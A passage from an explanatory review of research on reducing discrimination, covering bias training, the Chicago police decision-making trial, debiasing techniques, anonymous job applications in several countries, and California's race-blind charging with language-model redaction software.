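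However, the course may have had an effect that the trial did not detect. According to the 2020 evaluation, the effect of one course is very hard to find because so many other things influence whom the police stop. Untrained officers may also have learned some of the content from trained colleagues, which would make the two groups more alike. The last units took the course in April 2019 and the records end in May, so there is little data on them after the training.

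The evaluation also questions whether officers' implicit bias causes disparities in enforcement. When Worden and colleagues wrote it in 2020, no research had directly linked the two. If the disparities arise mainly from something else, such as where commanders send patrols, even an excellent course on implicit bias would do little to reduce them.

Some evidence on police training is more encouraging. Lois James and colleagues (2023) evaluated its effects on officers' behaviour and on public perceptions of discrimination. The improvements were small, despite the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's enthusiastic headline, *Anti-bias police training improved performance and reduced discrimination-based complaints significantly*. In *Test of police implicit bias training shows modest improvements* (2023), James calls the result a "tentative positive message" and suggests that longer courses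 tailored to each force might do more. The result gives some reason to keep testing police courses, including a different kind that researchers tried in Chicago, which taught officers to consider other explanations for what they saw.

### Decisions in other workplaces

Despite the popularity of diversity training, Paluck and colleagues found only six experiments on it from 2007 to 2019. The average effect was 0.3 standard deviations, but in the two largest studies it was 0.07. Only one experiment tested a course at a large employer as employers normally run it.

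Edward Chang and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a global company to take a short online course on either bias or another subject. Weeks later, the company invited employees to choose colleagues for informal mentoring over coffee and to nominate others for recognition of excellent work. The researchers counted how many women each person picked. Among groups that had been less supportive of women, the bias course improved attitudes but did not change these choices. Among groups that were already strongly supportive, and so presumably needed the course least, it changed some behaviour.

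Even the change in attitudes is open to question. The course used IAT results to tell many participants that they were biased against women, and participants then rated their own bias in a questionnaire. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that people may simply have repeated what they had been told. This objection does not apply to their choices of colleagues.

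Many other studies are too small to provide strong evidence. With 25 people in each group, an observed effect must reach about 0.57 SD to be statistically significant, which helps explain why the smallest published studies in the review by Paluck and colleagues reported such large effects. Small studies can also miss real benefits. If a course had an effect of 0.19 SD, the average in the largest studies, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

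Most of the experiments in that review also tested interventions much shorter than a day's training. Paluck and colleagues classed 76% of the studies as "light touch", meaning the intervention was easy, cheap and less than ten minutes long. Nearly two-thirds of the studies tried to reduce prejudice among college students, and only 2% took place at work. The review therefore provides a good deal of evidence on how brief exercises affect students' attitudes, but much less on employers' courses.

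Zirn and Wißhak included only studies that measured employees' behaviour at work at least a week after a course, and found 12. The average effect was 0.29 SD (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.47), but it depended heavily on who reported the behaviour.

| Studies | Number | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0.29 |
| Trainees reported their own behaviour | 9 | 0.40 |
| Other measures only | 2 | −0.04 |
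| Trainees set goals or planned actions | 7 | 0.44 |
| Trainees did not do so | 5 | 0.10 |

The twelfth study combined trainees' reports with those of others. The two studies that did not use trainees' reports were the experiment by Chang and colleagues and a 2004 study of county government managers by Sanchez and Medkik. A year after the course in the 2004 study, co-workers rated how the managers treated people from other cultures. Managers behaved worse after mandatory training, perhaps partly because they saw it as a punishment. Two studies are too few to prove that the average effect on independently measured behaviour is zero, but they suggest that much of the 0.40 reflects how trainees describe themselves.

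The bottom half of the table appears to support asking trainees to plan specific actions. This is plausible, because a recruiter who decides to compare every applicant with the job description knows exactly what to do. But *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* shows that all seven studies with planning used trainees' own reports of their behaviour, and that the only two studies without self-reports did not include planning. The apparent benefit of planning could therefore come partly from self-reports, which are more flattering.

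Evidence from health care has the same gaps. Of the 77 studies that Hagiwara and colleagues reviewed, seven randomly assigned people to training, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour. Five of the 77 measured behaviour, and none measured what happened to patients. More recent trials may not fill these gaps. Passmore, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diversity in Research*, randomly assigned research teams to a workshop on bias or one on the benefits of diversity. This design can show which workshop works better, but not whether either is better than no workshop.

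*Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025) included only studies that measured decisions, such as verdicts, grades and treatment, rather than proxies for them. Across 38 studies, changing the procedure consistently worked better than trying to change attitudes or awareness. Most of the studies used simulated decisions, often with lay people playing the professionals, so they are better evidence for which approach is more promising than for how much either would achieve at work.

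### Do weaker associations lead to fairer behaviour?

Some interventions try to weaken automatic associations directly, for example by having people imagine admirable members of a group. If this had a lasting effect, people might act more fairly without having to remember a strategy. Calvin Lai and colleagues tested 17 such methods of reducing racial bias, and nine lowered bias scores immediately. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* reports that in their follow-up, published in 2016, none of the nine was still effective after a delay of several hours to several days.

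Patrick Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) then pooled 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants. The interventions could shift automatic associations slightly. In the 63 studies that allowed them to examine behaviour, the researchers found no evidence that changing the associations changed what people did.

In Washington University in St. Louis' *Change the bias, change the behavior*, Lai offers several possible explanations. An intervention might change how people perform on the test without changing the association, much as someone could move the mercury in a thermometer without warming the room. The test might measure attitudes to a whole group while the behaviour involved one member. Something else might have happened between the test and the behaviour. Or the associations might not affect behaviour at all, though Lai finds this hard to accept given other research. The meta-analysis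 cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also relied mostly on students and brief interventions, so a larger and longer-lasting change in associations might still affect behaviour.

Longer follow-ups are uncommon, and some have no comparison group. In a small pilot with health care providers, *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias* (2025), 29 of 36 participants associated white adults with good qualities more than Black adults before the intervention, and 28 did three months afterwards. For children's faces, the number fell from 34 to 29, but the pilot had no comparison group of untrained providers, so we cannot tell whether the training caused the fall.

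### The habit-breaking programme

The psychologist Patricia Devine and her colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have the best claim to an exception. They treat bias as a habit that people can break if they notice it, care about its consequences and keep practising alternatives. Their course teaches five main strategies:

- replacing a stereotyped response with a different one
- imagining people who contradict the stereotype
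- looking for information about the individual
- taking the other person's perspective
- seeking more contact with members of the group

Cox (2022), in *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, argues that ordinary courses fail because they treat bias as a lack of information. Cox compares them to a dermatologist who explains the risk of skin cancer and assumes people will then wear sunscreen. The habit-breaking course instead gives people techniques to practise and encourages them to keep looking for their own biases long after the course ends.

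*Long-term reduction in implicit race bias* (Devine, Forscher and colleagues, 2012) reports the first experiment, with 91 students. All of them took a race IAT and learned their score, and 53 also received the training. Four and eight weeks later, the trained students' IAT scores were lower, while the others' had not fallen. The trained students also became more concerned about discrimination. The change lasted much longer than those other researchers had achieved, but the sample was small and the researchers did not observe how the students treated anyone.

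In a replication with 292 students, *Breaking the prejudice habit*, Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) found that IAT scores fell in both the trained and untrained groups. The students had taken the test every other day for two weeks, and Cox suggests that they simply got better at it. If so, the replication neither confirms nor refutes the original finding. The training's effect on awareness of bias also declined in the second week.

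Up to two years later, the researchers contacted some of the same students without revealing the connection. The students read an essay, supposedly for the university newspaper, which argued that racial stereotypes are useful. Both groups disagreed with it equally, but trained students were 64% more likely to write an objection for publication. This is one of the few signs that training can affect behaviour long afterwards. However, only 79 students took part, about a quarter of the original sample, and people who publicly oppose a stereotype may still judge others unfairly.

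Cox also reports a larger replication with 957 participants. This time IAT scores fell only in the trained group, and they were still lower six weeks later. Two to three years after the training, 320 participants took a test of how readily they made stereotyped assumptions. The trained participants stereotyped less, and the earlier fall in their IAT scores statistically accounted for some of the difference. That would make the programme an exception to the pattern Forscher, Lai and colleagues found. But participants whose IAT scores fell most may also have been the most willing to change, in which case the lower scores did not cause the later behaviour.

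*Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, a 2022 review, described the original IAT result as not reproduced, and the replication partly answers that criticism. Cox helped to develop the programme and delivers it to companies and public bodies, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the programme would be more persuasive.

### Hiring in university departments

Devine and colleagues also tested whether a version of the course focused on gender would change whom universities hire. They divided nearly all the science, engineering and medical departments at the University of Wisconsin–Madison into 92 groups, paired similar groups, and randomly chose one from each pair for a workshop. In two and a half hours, the workshop covered the usual strategies and had academics write down what they would do about gender bias. Three months later, staff in the trained departments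 reported doing more to promote gender equity.

*A gender bias habit-breaking intervention led to increased hiring of female faculty* (Devine, Forscher and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these reports matched what departments did by comparing hiring in the two years before the workshops with hiring in the two years after.

| | Women among new hires, before | Women among new hires, after |
|---|---|---|
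| Trained departments | 32% of 85 | 47% of 101 |
| Other departments | 33% of 109 | 32% of 113 |

The rise in the trained departments is large enough to matter. If the share of women had stayed at 32%, these departments would have hired about 32 women after the workshops instead of about 47. Measuring hiring also avoids relying on self-report. A survey a month after the workshop would have missed this effect, which took two years of appointments to appear.

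The difference of about 15 appointments is still a small basis for a general conclusion. In the preregistered analysis, the odds that a new hire was a woman rose 2.23 times as much in trained departments as in the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 5.41, where 1 means no effect, and the result narrowly misses conventional significance (p = 0.07). Devine and colleagues could not enlarge the sample because they had already included almost every eligible department. The trial is too promising to dismiss, but *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* overstates the evidence by presenting the increase in hiring as a straightforward success.

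The share of women on the staff barely changed, partly because new hires are a small fraction of any department. It rose from 22% to 24% in the trained departments and from 21% to 23% in the others. After the workshops, women made up a larger share of those who left the trained departments, mainly because fewer men were leaving.

The results also don't show how the workshop might have worked. Selection committees may have judged women more fairly, or encouraged more of them to apply. Surveys suggested that the trained departments had become better places to work, so more women may have accepted offers. Only the first explanation would mean that the training had reduced bias in judging candidates. Repeating the study at several universities, and recording who applied, who received an offer and who accepted, could distinguish between these explanations.

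## Does training people to consider other explanations reduce unequal treatment?

Most bias courses tell people that they may be prejudiced and ask them to guard against it. Another approach teaches people to look for more than one explanation of what they see, without mentioning prejudice. The reasoning is that people rely on stereotypes most when they judge quickly from ambiguous evidence, because a stereotype supplies the missing information. Suppose a recruiter notices a two-year gap in an immigrant's CV and assumes that nobody wanted to hire him. If she habitually asks what else could explain it, she may think of childcare, or a foreign qualification that took two years to convert, and check before rejecting him.

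Police officers face the same problem with much less time. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) gives the example of a teenager who throws a bottle into the street and runs when an officer shouts. The officer may decide that the boy is guilty of something worse, chase him and arrest him for obstruction, when he ran only because he was frightened. Dube and colleagues developed a course called Situational Decision-Making, which teaches officers to consider other explanations for what they see, and tested it in a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago officers.

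### What the officers practised

The course consisted of four sessions of four hours each, usually several weeks apart, so that officers could try the techniques at work and discuss them at the next session. They learned to notice when a situation was making them angry or afraid, and practised breathing exercises while listening to recordings of difficult radio calls. They also learned about "thinking traps", such as assuming the worst, taking someone's behaviour as a personal insult, or looking only for evidence that fits a first impression. In an exercise called "camera view", officers could describe only what a camera would record, such as a man refusing to show his ID, and not interpretations such as disrespect.

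Officers also watched videos of ambiguous scenes and wrote down their explanations before comparing them with other people's. In one video, a man beside a dumpster shouts and waves a bottle at someone out of view. The real man had schizophrenia and was not threatening anyone.

The last two sessions used a simulator that projects life-sized people onto a screen. Officers could talk to these people or use adapted guns, Tasers and pepper spray, and a trainer controlled how the people responded. After each scenario, trainers asked officers how they had interpreted it, what evidence they had, and what else could have been happening. About 60% of the scenarios were threatening, so the course did not simply teach officers that people are harmless. The course had no module on race, although trainers mentioned stereotypes as one way of overgeneralising.

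### Tests four months later

Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 1,059 officers to the course, while the other 1,011 took other police training. About four months after the course, 1,696 of the officers took a set of tests. In one, they watched a nine-second video in which police stop a driver, who immediately jumps out and opens the rear door. Small details show that he has stopped near a hospital. Among officers who had not taken the course, 58% suggested that the driver might need help. The course raised this share by about six percentage points, although officers who took it did not offer more explanations in total.

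Officers also looked at photographs of scenes such as a person reaching through a car window, who might be a thief or might have locked the keys inside. Trained officers remembered more details that went against their conclusion (by 0.10 SD) and were slightly less likely to conclude that they were seeing a crime (by 0.05 SD). In the simulator, they talked to people more. They were also more likely to shoot at people who posed a direct threat, but no more likely to shoot at people who didn't. These results are harder to interpret because trained officers had practised in the simulator.

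The researchers randomly varied whether the photographs showed a Black or a white person. Untrained officers saw criminal intent in 49% of the white people and only 36% of the Black people, but Dube and colleagues suspect that officers gave the answers they thought researchers wanted to hear. The photographs therefore don't provide a direct test of racial bias, and the evidence on unequal treatment has to come from police records.

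### Force and arrests

The records cover the four months after training. The rates below are per 1,000 officers per month, and the confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Untrained officers | Change with training | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force | 38.1 | −8.9 (−23%) | −17.8 to 0.0 |
| Discretionary arrests | 36.8 | −8.5 (−23%) | −16.9 to −0.1 |
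| All arrests of Black people | 2,017 | −222 (−11%) | −424 to −20 |
| All arrests of other people | 605 | −21 (−3%) | −96 to +55 |

Discretionary arrests are for charges such as disorderly conduct or obstructing an officer, where the officer could often have settled the matter another way. An arrest appears in the records once for every officer involved, so the totals are higher than the number of people arrested.

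The estimated 23% reduction in the use of force is large, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of nearly half to none. The p-values are 0.051 for force and 0.048 for discretionary arrests, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Without adjustment for officers' characteristics, they rise to 0.09 and 0.08. The trial provides reasonable evidence that the course had some effect, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

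An index of officers' activity, which covers traffic stops, warrants, recovered guns and much else, did not fall, so they did not achieve these results by avoiding work. Trained officers also took about half as many days off for injuries. However, arrests outside the discretionary category, all of which the index includes, fell by 9% (p = 0.051). Officers were therefore about as active overall but made fewer arrests. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the people they didn't arrest had done, which the totals don't record.

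The effects seem to have faded. Over a full year, the reduction was 12% for use of force, which is not statistically significant, and 18% for discretionary arrests. The estimates for the later months are too imprecise to tell when the effects began to fade. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, suggests refresher courses, but the trial did not test any.

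### How strong is the racial result?

The fall in arrests of Black people matters most for unequal treatment, but it was not a main outcome of the trial. Dube and colleagues' analysis plan listed race only as a way to subdivide the results, and they examined arrests by race in more depth after a referee suggested it. They publicly registered the trial in July 2023, more than two years after the training ended, and still did not list race among the primary outcomes. They corrected the main results for the number of outcomes tested, but not the results by race. Because the fall in arrests of Black people is a secondary finding with a p-value of 0.03, a second trial is needed to confirm it.

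A fall in arrests of Black people does not necessarily reduce the disparity. Officers in the trial made more than three times as many arrests of Black people as of everyone else, so the same percentage reduction for both groups would prevent many more arrests of Black people without changing the ratio. Dube and colleagues found that the changes for the two groups differed significantly, but they compared numbers of arrests, not percentages. The confidence interval for the percentage change in arrests of other people runs from a 16% fall to a 9% rise, which includes the 11% fall for Black people. The best estimate is that the ratio of Black to other arrests fell from 3.3 to 3.1, but it may not have changed.

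The contrast was larger for discretionary arrests, which fell by 28% for Black people and did not detectably change for others. But untrained officers made fewer than six such arrests of non-Black people per 1,000 officers per month, so the estimate for that group is very uncertain. We also cannot tell from arrest records whether officers treated comparable people alike.

These results are still more encouraging than those of the New York police trial, where a course on implicit bias had no significant effect on racial disparities in enforcement. The Chicago course may have done better because it taught police about judgement instead of prejudice, but it was also long, spread over months and full of practice, and any of these features could explain the difference. The trial also did not test the habit of considering other explanations separately from the breathing exercises or the simulator.

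According to J-PAL, Ohio's police training commission has approved the course for statewide use. The researchers who evaluated it also developed it. The project's web page, the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Situational Decision-Making (Sit-D)*, describes no trial outside Chicago. There is also little evidence from similar courses. In *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training*, Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) report that a 2020 review found 64 evaluations of training in calming conflicts, mostly in nursing and psychiatry, and none in policing. Ohio could help test whether the course works outside Chicago by training its departments in a random order.

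### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston had tested the course's central technique decades earlier, in *Considering the opposite* (1984). They argued that many biased judgements arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. In one experiment, they studied how people judge new evidence on social issues, which people tend to accept when it suits their views and look for flaws in when it doesn't. In the other, they studied impressions of someone's personality, which people tend to test by looking for signs that they were right. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

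Considering the opposite gives a recruiter a specific task, which an instruction to be fair does not. She might ask whether she would have minded the gap in the CV if the applicant had been a native, or what she would expect to see if he were an excellent candidate.

The technique can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. When experts listed arguments against a suggested figure, the figure influenced their estimates less. Neither this study nor the experiments by Lord and colleagues measured prejudice against a group, so they support the technique in general but not its use against discrimination.

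### Does the skill transfer to new problems?

People often fail to apply good reasoning outside the setting where they learned it. Weather forecasters, for example, judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) cite this example in *Debiasing Decisions* and test whether one training session can have wider effects. Participants either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video.

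The first experiment covered three errors, including the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. Of the errors studied, this one is probably the closest to prejudice. A recruiter who makes it will blame an applicant's late arrival on laziness instead of a cancelled train. Average bias scores across the three errors were 46% lower immediately after the game and 35% lower two months later. For the video, the reductions were 19% and 20%. Players also improved on kinds of problem that the game had not taught.

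There was no untrained group, so part of these reductions could come from taking similar tests several times. Repeated testing can't explain why the game worked better than the video, because both groups took the same tests. Morewedge and colleagues think personal feedback and practice made the difference.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, gave the same game to business students in Paris. In an apparently unrelated class, the students decided whether a motor-racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. Only students who looked for evidence against racing could see from the data that the team should withdraw. Among students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. Sellier and colleagues call this a 29% reduction, but it works out to 19%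 from these two percentages.

The students picked their own training dates, so those who played early may have been different to begin with. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for grades, and when they compared only students who had played within a few days before or after the class. This is fairly good evidence that people can apply the lesson without a reminder. But the students were judging an engine, and no stereotype would affect how reliable it seemed. No participant in either study had to choose between people whose names suggested different ethnic backgrounds.

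### Is slower thinking fairer?

Some experiments on time pressure support advising people to slow down. In 2001, the psychologist Keith Payne briefly showed people a Black or a white face, followed by a picture of a gun or a tool. When they had only half a second to respond, they mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Black face than after a white one. Without a deadline, they made few such mistakes.

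Giving people more time to decide may reduce their errors without making the remaining ones any fairer. Suppose a hurried recruiter wrongly rejects 20 good applicants, 12 immigrants and 8 natives. With more time, she wrongly rejects only 10, 6 immigrants and 4 natives. The gap has shrunk from four people to two, but immigrants still make up 60% of those wrongly rejected. Jordan Axt and Calvin Lai (2019) found this pattern in laboratory selection tasks, where making people wait reduced their errors but not their tendency to favour one group.

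People can also use extra thought to justify a decision they have already made. In experiments Michael Norton and colleagues published in 2004, people chose between a man and a woman for a stereotypically male job. One candidate had more education and the other had more experience. People tended to choose the man whichever qualification he had, and gave that qualification more weight. They probably felt they had thought it through. One remedy is to commit to the criteria before seeing the candidates.

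The training studies also suggest that how people think matters more than how long they take. The trained Chicago officers spent no longer looking at the photographs than their untrained colleagues and reached their conclusions slightly faster, which surprised the researchers. In Paris, students' scores on a test of how readily they question an intuitive answer did not predict whether they chose to race. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not reliably more arguments against it. The training may have helped mainly by making students less likely to keep adding reasons for their first idea, although the reasons people write down are not always their real ones.

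### Conversations about another person's experience

Taking another person's perspective is different from considering other explanations, and it may change how people feel about a group. In a 2016 experiment in South Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent 56 canvassers to talk to 501 voters on their doorsteps. Some voters had a roughly ten-minute conversation that encouraged them to see things from transgender people's point of view, for example by recalling a time when others had judged them for being different. These conversations reduced prejudice, and the effect lasted at least three months. It was larger than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012.

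Few interventions of any length have changed attitudes for so long. Broockman and Kalla's later research suggests that hearing about another person's experiences may matter more than imagining oneself in a similar position. If so, a recruiter would do better to listen to immigrants than to imagine their lives. But the South Florida study measured voters' attitudes, including their support for a law against discrimination, and did not observe whether they treated transgender people more fairly when hiring or choosing a tenant.

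## Does hiding a person's group make decisions fairer?

Feedback, training and doorstep conversations try to change the person who decides. An employer can instead remove names from applications, which researchers call *blinding*. A recruiter cannot react to information she doesn't have, whatever the source of her bias, and she doesn't need to accept that she is biased or remember a technique.

### What blinding needs in order to work

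Blinding can still fail. An application without a name may contain *proxies*, details that indirectly reveal the applicant's group, such as a degree from Damascus. Recruiters also learn the names at the interview, where a prejudiced recruiter can reject the people she would otherwise have rejected on paper.

Blinding also helps a group only if the recruiter would otherwise have treated it worse. Suppose a recruiter who sees names would invite 12 natives and 8 immigrants from two equally qualified groups. Without names or other details that reveal group membership, she should invite about 10 of each, so immigrants gain about two interviews. If she would otherwise have invited 8 natives and 12 immigrants, immigrants lose about two interviews instead.

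### The French trial

In 2006 France passed a law requiring employers to remove names and addresses from job applications, but the government never put it into force. In 2009 it decided to test the idea first, in a randomised trial run through the public employment service, Pôle Emploi. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports the results.

J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France* describes how the trial of anonymous CVs worked. Pôle Emploi invited firms with more than 50 employees that had asked it to preselect applicants for jobs lasting over three months. Firms could refuse, but 62% (1,005) agreed. For each vacancy, an adviser picked out applicants with the required skills. The firm then received, at random, either ordinary CVs or CVs without name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status or number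 of children. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants for 598 vacancies. They classed applicants as minority if they had an immigrant background or came from a deprived neighbourhood.

Minority applicants were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview when firms saw ordinary CVs, and about 13 points less likely when the CVs were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Anonymity changed whom firms chose, but they held as many interviews as before and took no longer to fill their vacancies.

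In the early results, anonymity helped women whose application went to a man. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that it weakened men's tendency to recruit men and women's tendency to recruit women. Young recruiters also favoured young applicants less. Blinding worked as its supporters expect in these cases because the recruiters had been favouring people like themselves. Whether women gain overall depends on how many of the recruiters are men.

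### Why anonymity backfired

Behaghel and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. One is that the fairer firms volunteered. When firms could see names, those that joined the trial were more likely to interview and hire minority applicants than those that had refused, so anonymity had little discrimination to remove. Random assignment makes the comparison between named and anonymous CVs reliable for participating firms, but it cannot show what anonymity would have done at the 38% that declined.

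Selection explains only why the gap was small at first. Behaghel and colleagues attribute its growth to the *attenuation of negative signals*, meaning that recruiters who knew an applicant belonged to a minority gave less weight to weaknesses in the CV, such as periods out of work. The researchers quoted in The Connexion suggested that recruiters excuse mistakes in French when they see a foreign name, or attribute limited experience to a deprived neighbourhood. Recruiters have no reason to make these allowances when the name and address are hidden.

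Suppose a recruiter scores 100 natives and 100 immigrants who are equally good apart from gaps in their careers. She normally deducts ten points for a gap. If she knows the applicant is an immigrant, she deducts only four, because other employers may have turned him away unfairly.

| | Applicants with a career gap | Average deduction, names shown | Average deduction, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
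| Natives | 20 of 100 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Immigrants | 60 of 100 | 2.4 points | 6.0 points |

Hiding the names increases the difference between the groups from 0.4 to 4 points, although the recruiter has no prejudice against immigrants and now treats identical CVs identically.

If discrimination elsewhere caused many of the immigrants' career gaps, a gap is weaker evidence against an immigrant than against a native, and a recruiter who makes allowance for that judges more accurately. If she allows too much, she favours immigrants, and anonymity corrects this. Records of interviews and hires cannot establish whether the allowance was fair, because they don't show how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

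The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The trial was a good reason not to offer anonymous CVs as a voluntary service, but a weaker reason to reject a legal requirement, which would also have covered the firms that refused to take part.

### When managers cannot opt out

A pilot by the City of Helsinki comes closer to testing mandatory anonymity. Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023), in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, studied 13 job titles for which the city required anonymous applications between February and December 2020. Personnel staff gave managers summaries without names, addresses, ages, language skills, places of study or exact dates of employment. Managers saw the full files only after sending interview invitations.

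Overall, 4% of applicants with foreign-sounding names got an interview, compared with 8% of those with Finnish-sounding names. The researchers compared how this gap changed in the pilot's 13 job titles and in the city's other jobs. The pilot raised the interview chances of applicants with foreign-sounding names by about five percentage points relative to those with Finnish-sounding names, enough to close the gap. The effect on hiring was at least as large, so managers do not seem to have reversed their choices after meeting the applicants.

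The hiring result is based on few appointments. The pilot covered 99 vacancies, but only 62 have a recorded hire, and this information was missing more often for pilot vacancies than for others. The researchers could confirm that staff had removed the identifying details for only 44 of the 99. If staff left names on the applications for the rest, the true effect of anonymity could be larger than the estimate, or something else about the pilot may have encouraged managers to choose differently.

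Helsinki made anonymity voluntary in 2021. The managers who then chose it were younger, more often men and more often Finnish speakers than those who did not. Kanninen and colleagues had no measure of the managers' prejudice, so this doesn't confirm the French explanation, but it does show that a voluntary scheme can attract an unrepresentative group.

An earlier Swedish pilot had a less encouraging result at the final stage. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) followed 3,529 applicants for 109 municipal jobs in Gothenburg. Two city districts used anonymous forms and a third did not. In the third, applicants of non-Western origin were nine percentage points less likely to get an interview than Swedes with similar qualifications, and women were six points less likely than men. Neither difference was detectable in the anonymous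 districts. Anonymity raised both groups' chances of an interview by an estimated eight points.

Women also received more job offers in the anonymous districts, but non-Western applicants did not. Managers may have discriminated against immigrants at the interview instead, but the pilot was too small to establish this, since only 167 people in the whole study received an offer. Given the standard error, anonymity could have changed non-Western applicants' chances of an offer by anything from −4 to +4 points. Their disadvantage in the ordinary district was only two points, so the pilot could easily have missed the effect even if anonymity had eliminated that disadvantage.

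The result for women is also less clear than it seems. Women who reached an interview were much more successful in the anonymous districts, but hidden names cannot directly explain this because the managers knew their sex by then. The districts were not chosen at random, and their managers may have differed in other ways.

Blinding written applications does nothing at the interview stage, but an employer can try to preserve its gains by asking every candidate the same interview questions.

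### Employers who already favour the group

In 2010, Germany began a pilot of anonymous applications with volunteer employers. The results varied with how the employers had treated applicants beforehand. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* concludes that the method can reduce discrimination only where discrimination is high. Anonymous applications can also hinder deliberate efforts to recruit a more diverse staff. The personnel department of the comparison district in Gothenburg had been sceptical of them for this reason, because it was already trying to hire more immigrants.

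In *Going blind to see more clearly* (2017), an Australian government behavioural research team asked more than 2,000 public servants to shortlist candidates for a fictitious senior job. Those who saw names slightly favoured women and ethnic minorities, so removing the names would have reduced these candidates' chances. The participants were not filling a real vacancy, and some may have wanted to appear fair. Still, an employer with similar results would have little reason to expect anonymous applications to help women or minorities.

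Before changing anything, an employer can test whether hiding names would affect its decisions by giving some recruiters named applications and others anonymous copies of the same ones, then comparing whom they choose. The Gothenburg and Helsinki pilots suggest that hiding names can help people get interviews when their names would otherwise count against them. But employers who are keen to try it may need it least, as the French and Australian results suggest.

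### Auditions behind a screen

The most famous example of blinding comes from American orchestras, many of which began auditioning musicians behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse used audition records to compare how the same musicians did with and without the screen. Their best-known estimate is that the screen raised a woman's chances of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

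Auditions are unusually well suited to blinding, because the panel can hear most of what it needs to judge and the sound of a violin reveals little about the player's sex. A CV contains many more details that hint at the applicant's group, and a recruiter may need some of them.

The study's statistical evidence is weak. In the simplest comparison, women generally did worse relative to men when auditions were screened. Goldin and Rouse thought this was because screens had encouraged less accomplished women to audition, an explanation Åslund and Nordström Skans also note. That is plausible, and comparing the same musicians with and without screens is a sensible way to deal with it, but it leaves far fewer auditions to analyze. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their estimates were imprecise and that one consistently pointed in the opposite direction. In 2019 critics, including the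 statistician Andrew Gelman, argued that the data were too noisy to support the large effects that people quote. The study is suggestive evidence that screens helped women, but the 50% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

### Race-blind charging in California

Prosecutors decide whether to charge someone largely by reading police reports, which are full of names, descriptions and addresses. Since January 2025, a 2022 California law has required them to make a first decision from a version of the report without direct racial information. Law360 (2025) reported that some offices missed the deadline, citing a lack of money and computer problems.

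Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood developed software for this purpose called bc2, which they describe in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). It converts a report into text, then uses a language model to find the narrative and replace identifying details with placeholders such as "Victim 3". This is harder than searching for a list of words, because "Black" may describe a suspect or a car, and "Will" may be a name or a verb. Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

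The researchers tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from around the United States. After redaction, 3.3% of the narratives still contained a name, an explicit mention of race or a relevant physical description. The figure was 6.7% when precise locations, which the software also tries to remove, were included. An earlier version had failed on 30%, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. Walia and colleagues corrected these errors and measured the improvement on the same reports, so the software may do somewhat worse on new ones.

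Even perfect redaction leaves clues to race. To measure how many, the researchers had a language model rate the clues in 1,445 reports, such as clothing, housing and ways of speaking, and used a statistical model to combine the ratings into a prediction. Take two reports from the same county, one about a White person and one about a non-White person. Someone guessing at random would identify which is which half the time. The model's success depended on the information available to it:

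| Information available | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| The full report | 82% |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 70% |
| What remains after bc2's additional redactions | 63% |
| Only the county, the alleged offence and basic features of the report | 53% |

The last row is a realistic minimum, because prosecutors know which county they work in and must know the alleged offence. Relative to that minimum, the legally required redactions remove about two-fifths of the racial information in a full report, and bc2 removes about two-thirds. An experienced local prosecutor might predict a person's race better or worse than the model.

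The wording of the law helps explain why so much remains. An earlier draft from the California Legislature would have required removing "all means" of identifying race, but the final text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers only "direct means". The narrower wording is easier to comply with, since nearly anything in a report could be an indirect clue. Some clues are also evidence, and Walia and colleagues argue for keeping a victim's exact words even if the dialect suggests the speaker's race. But they recommend that California require redacting locations too.

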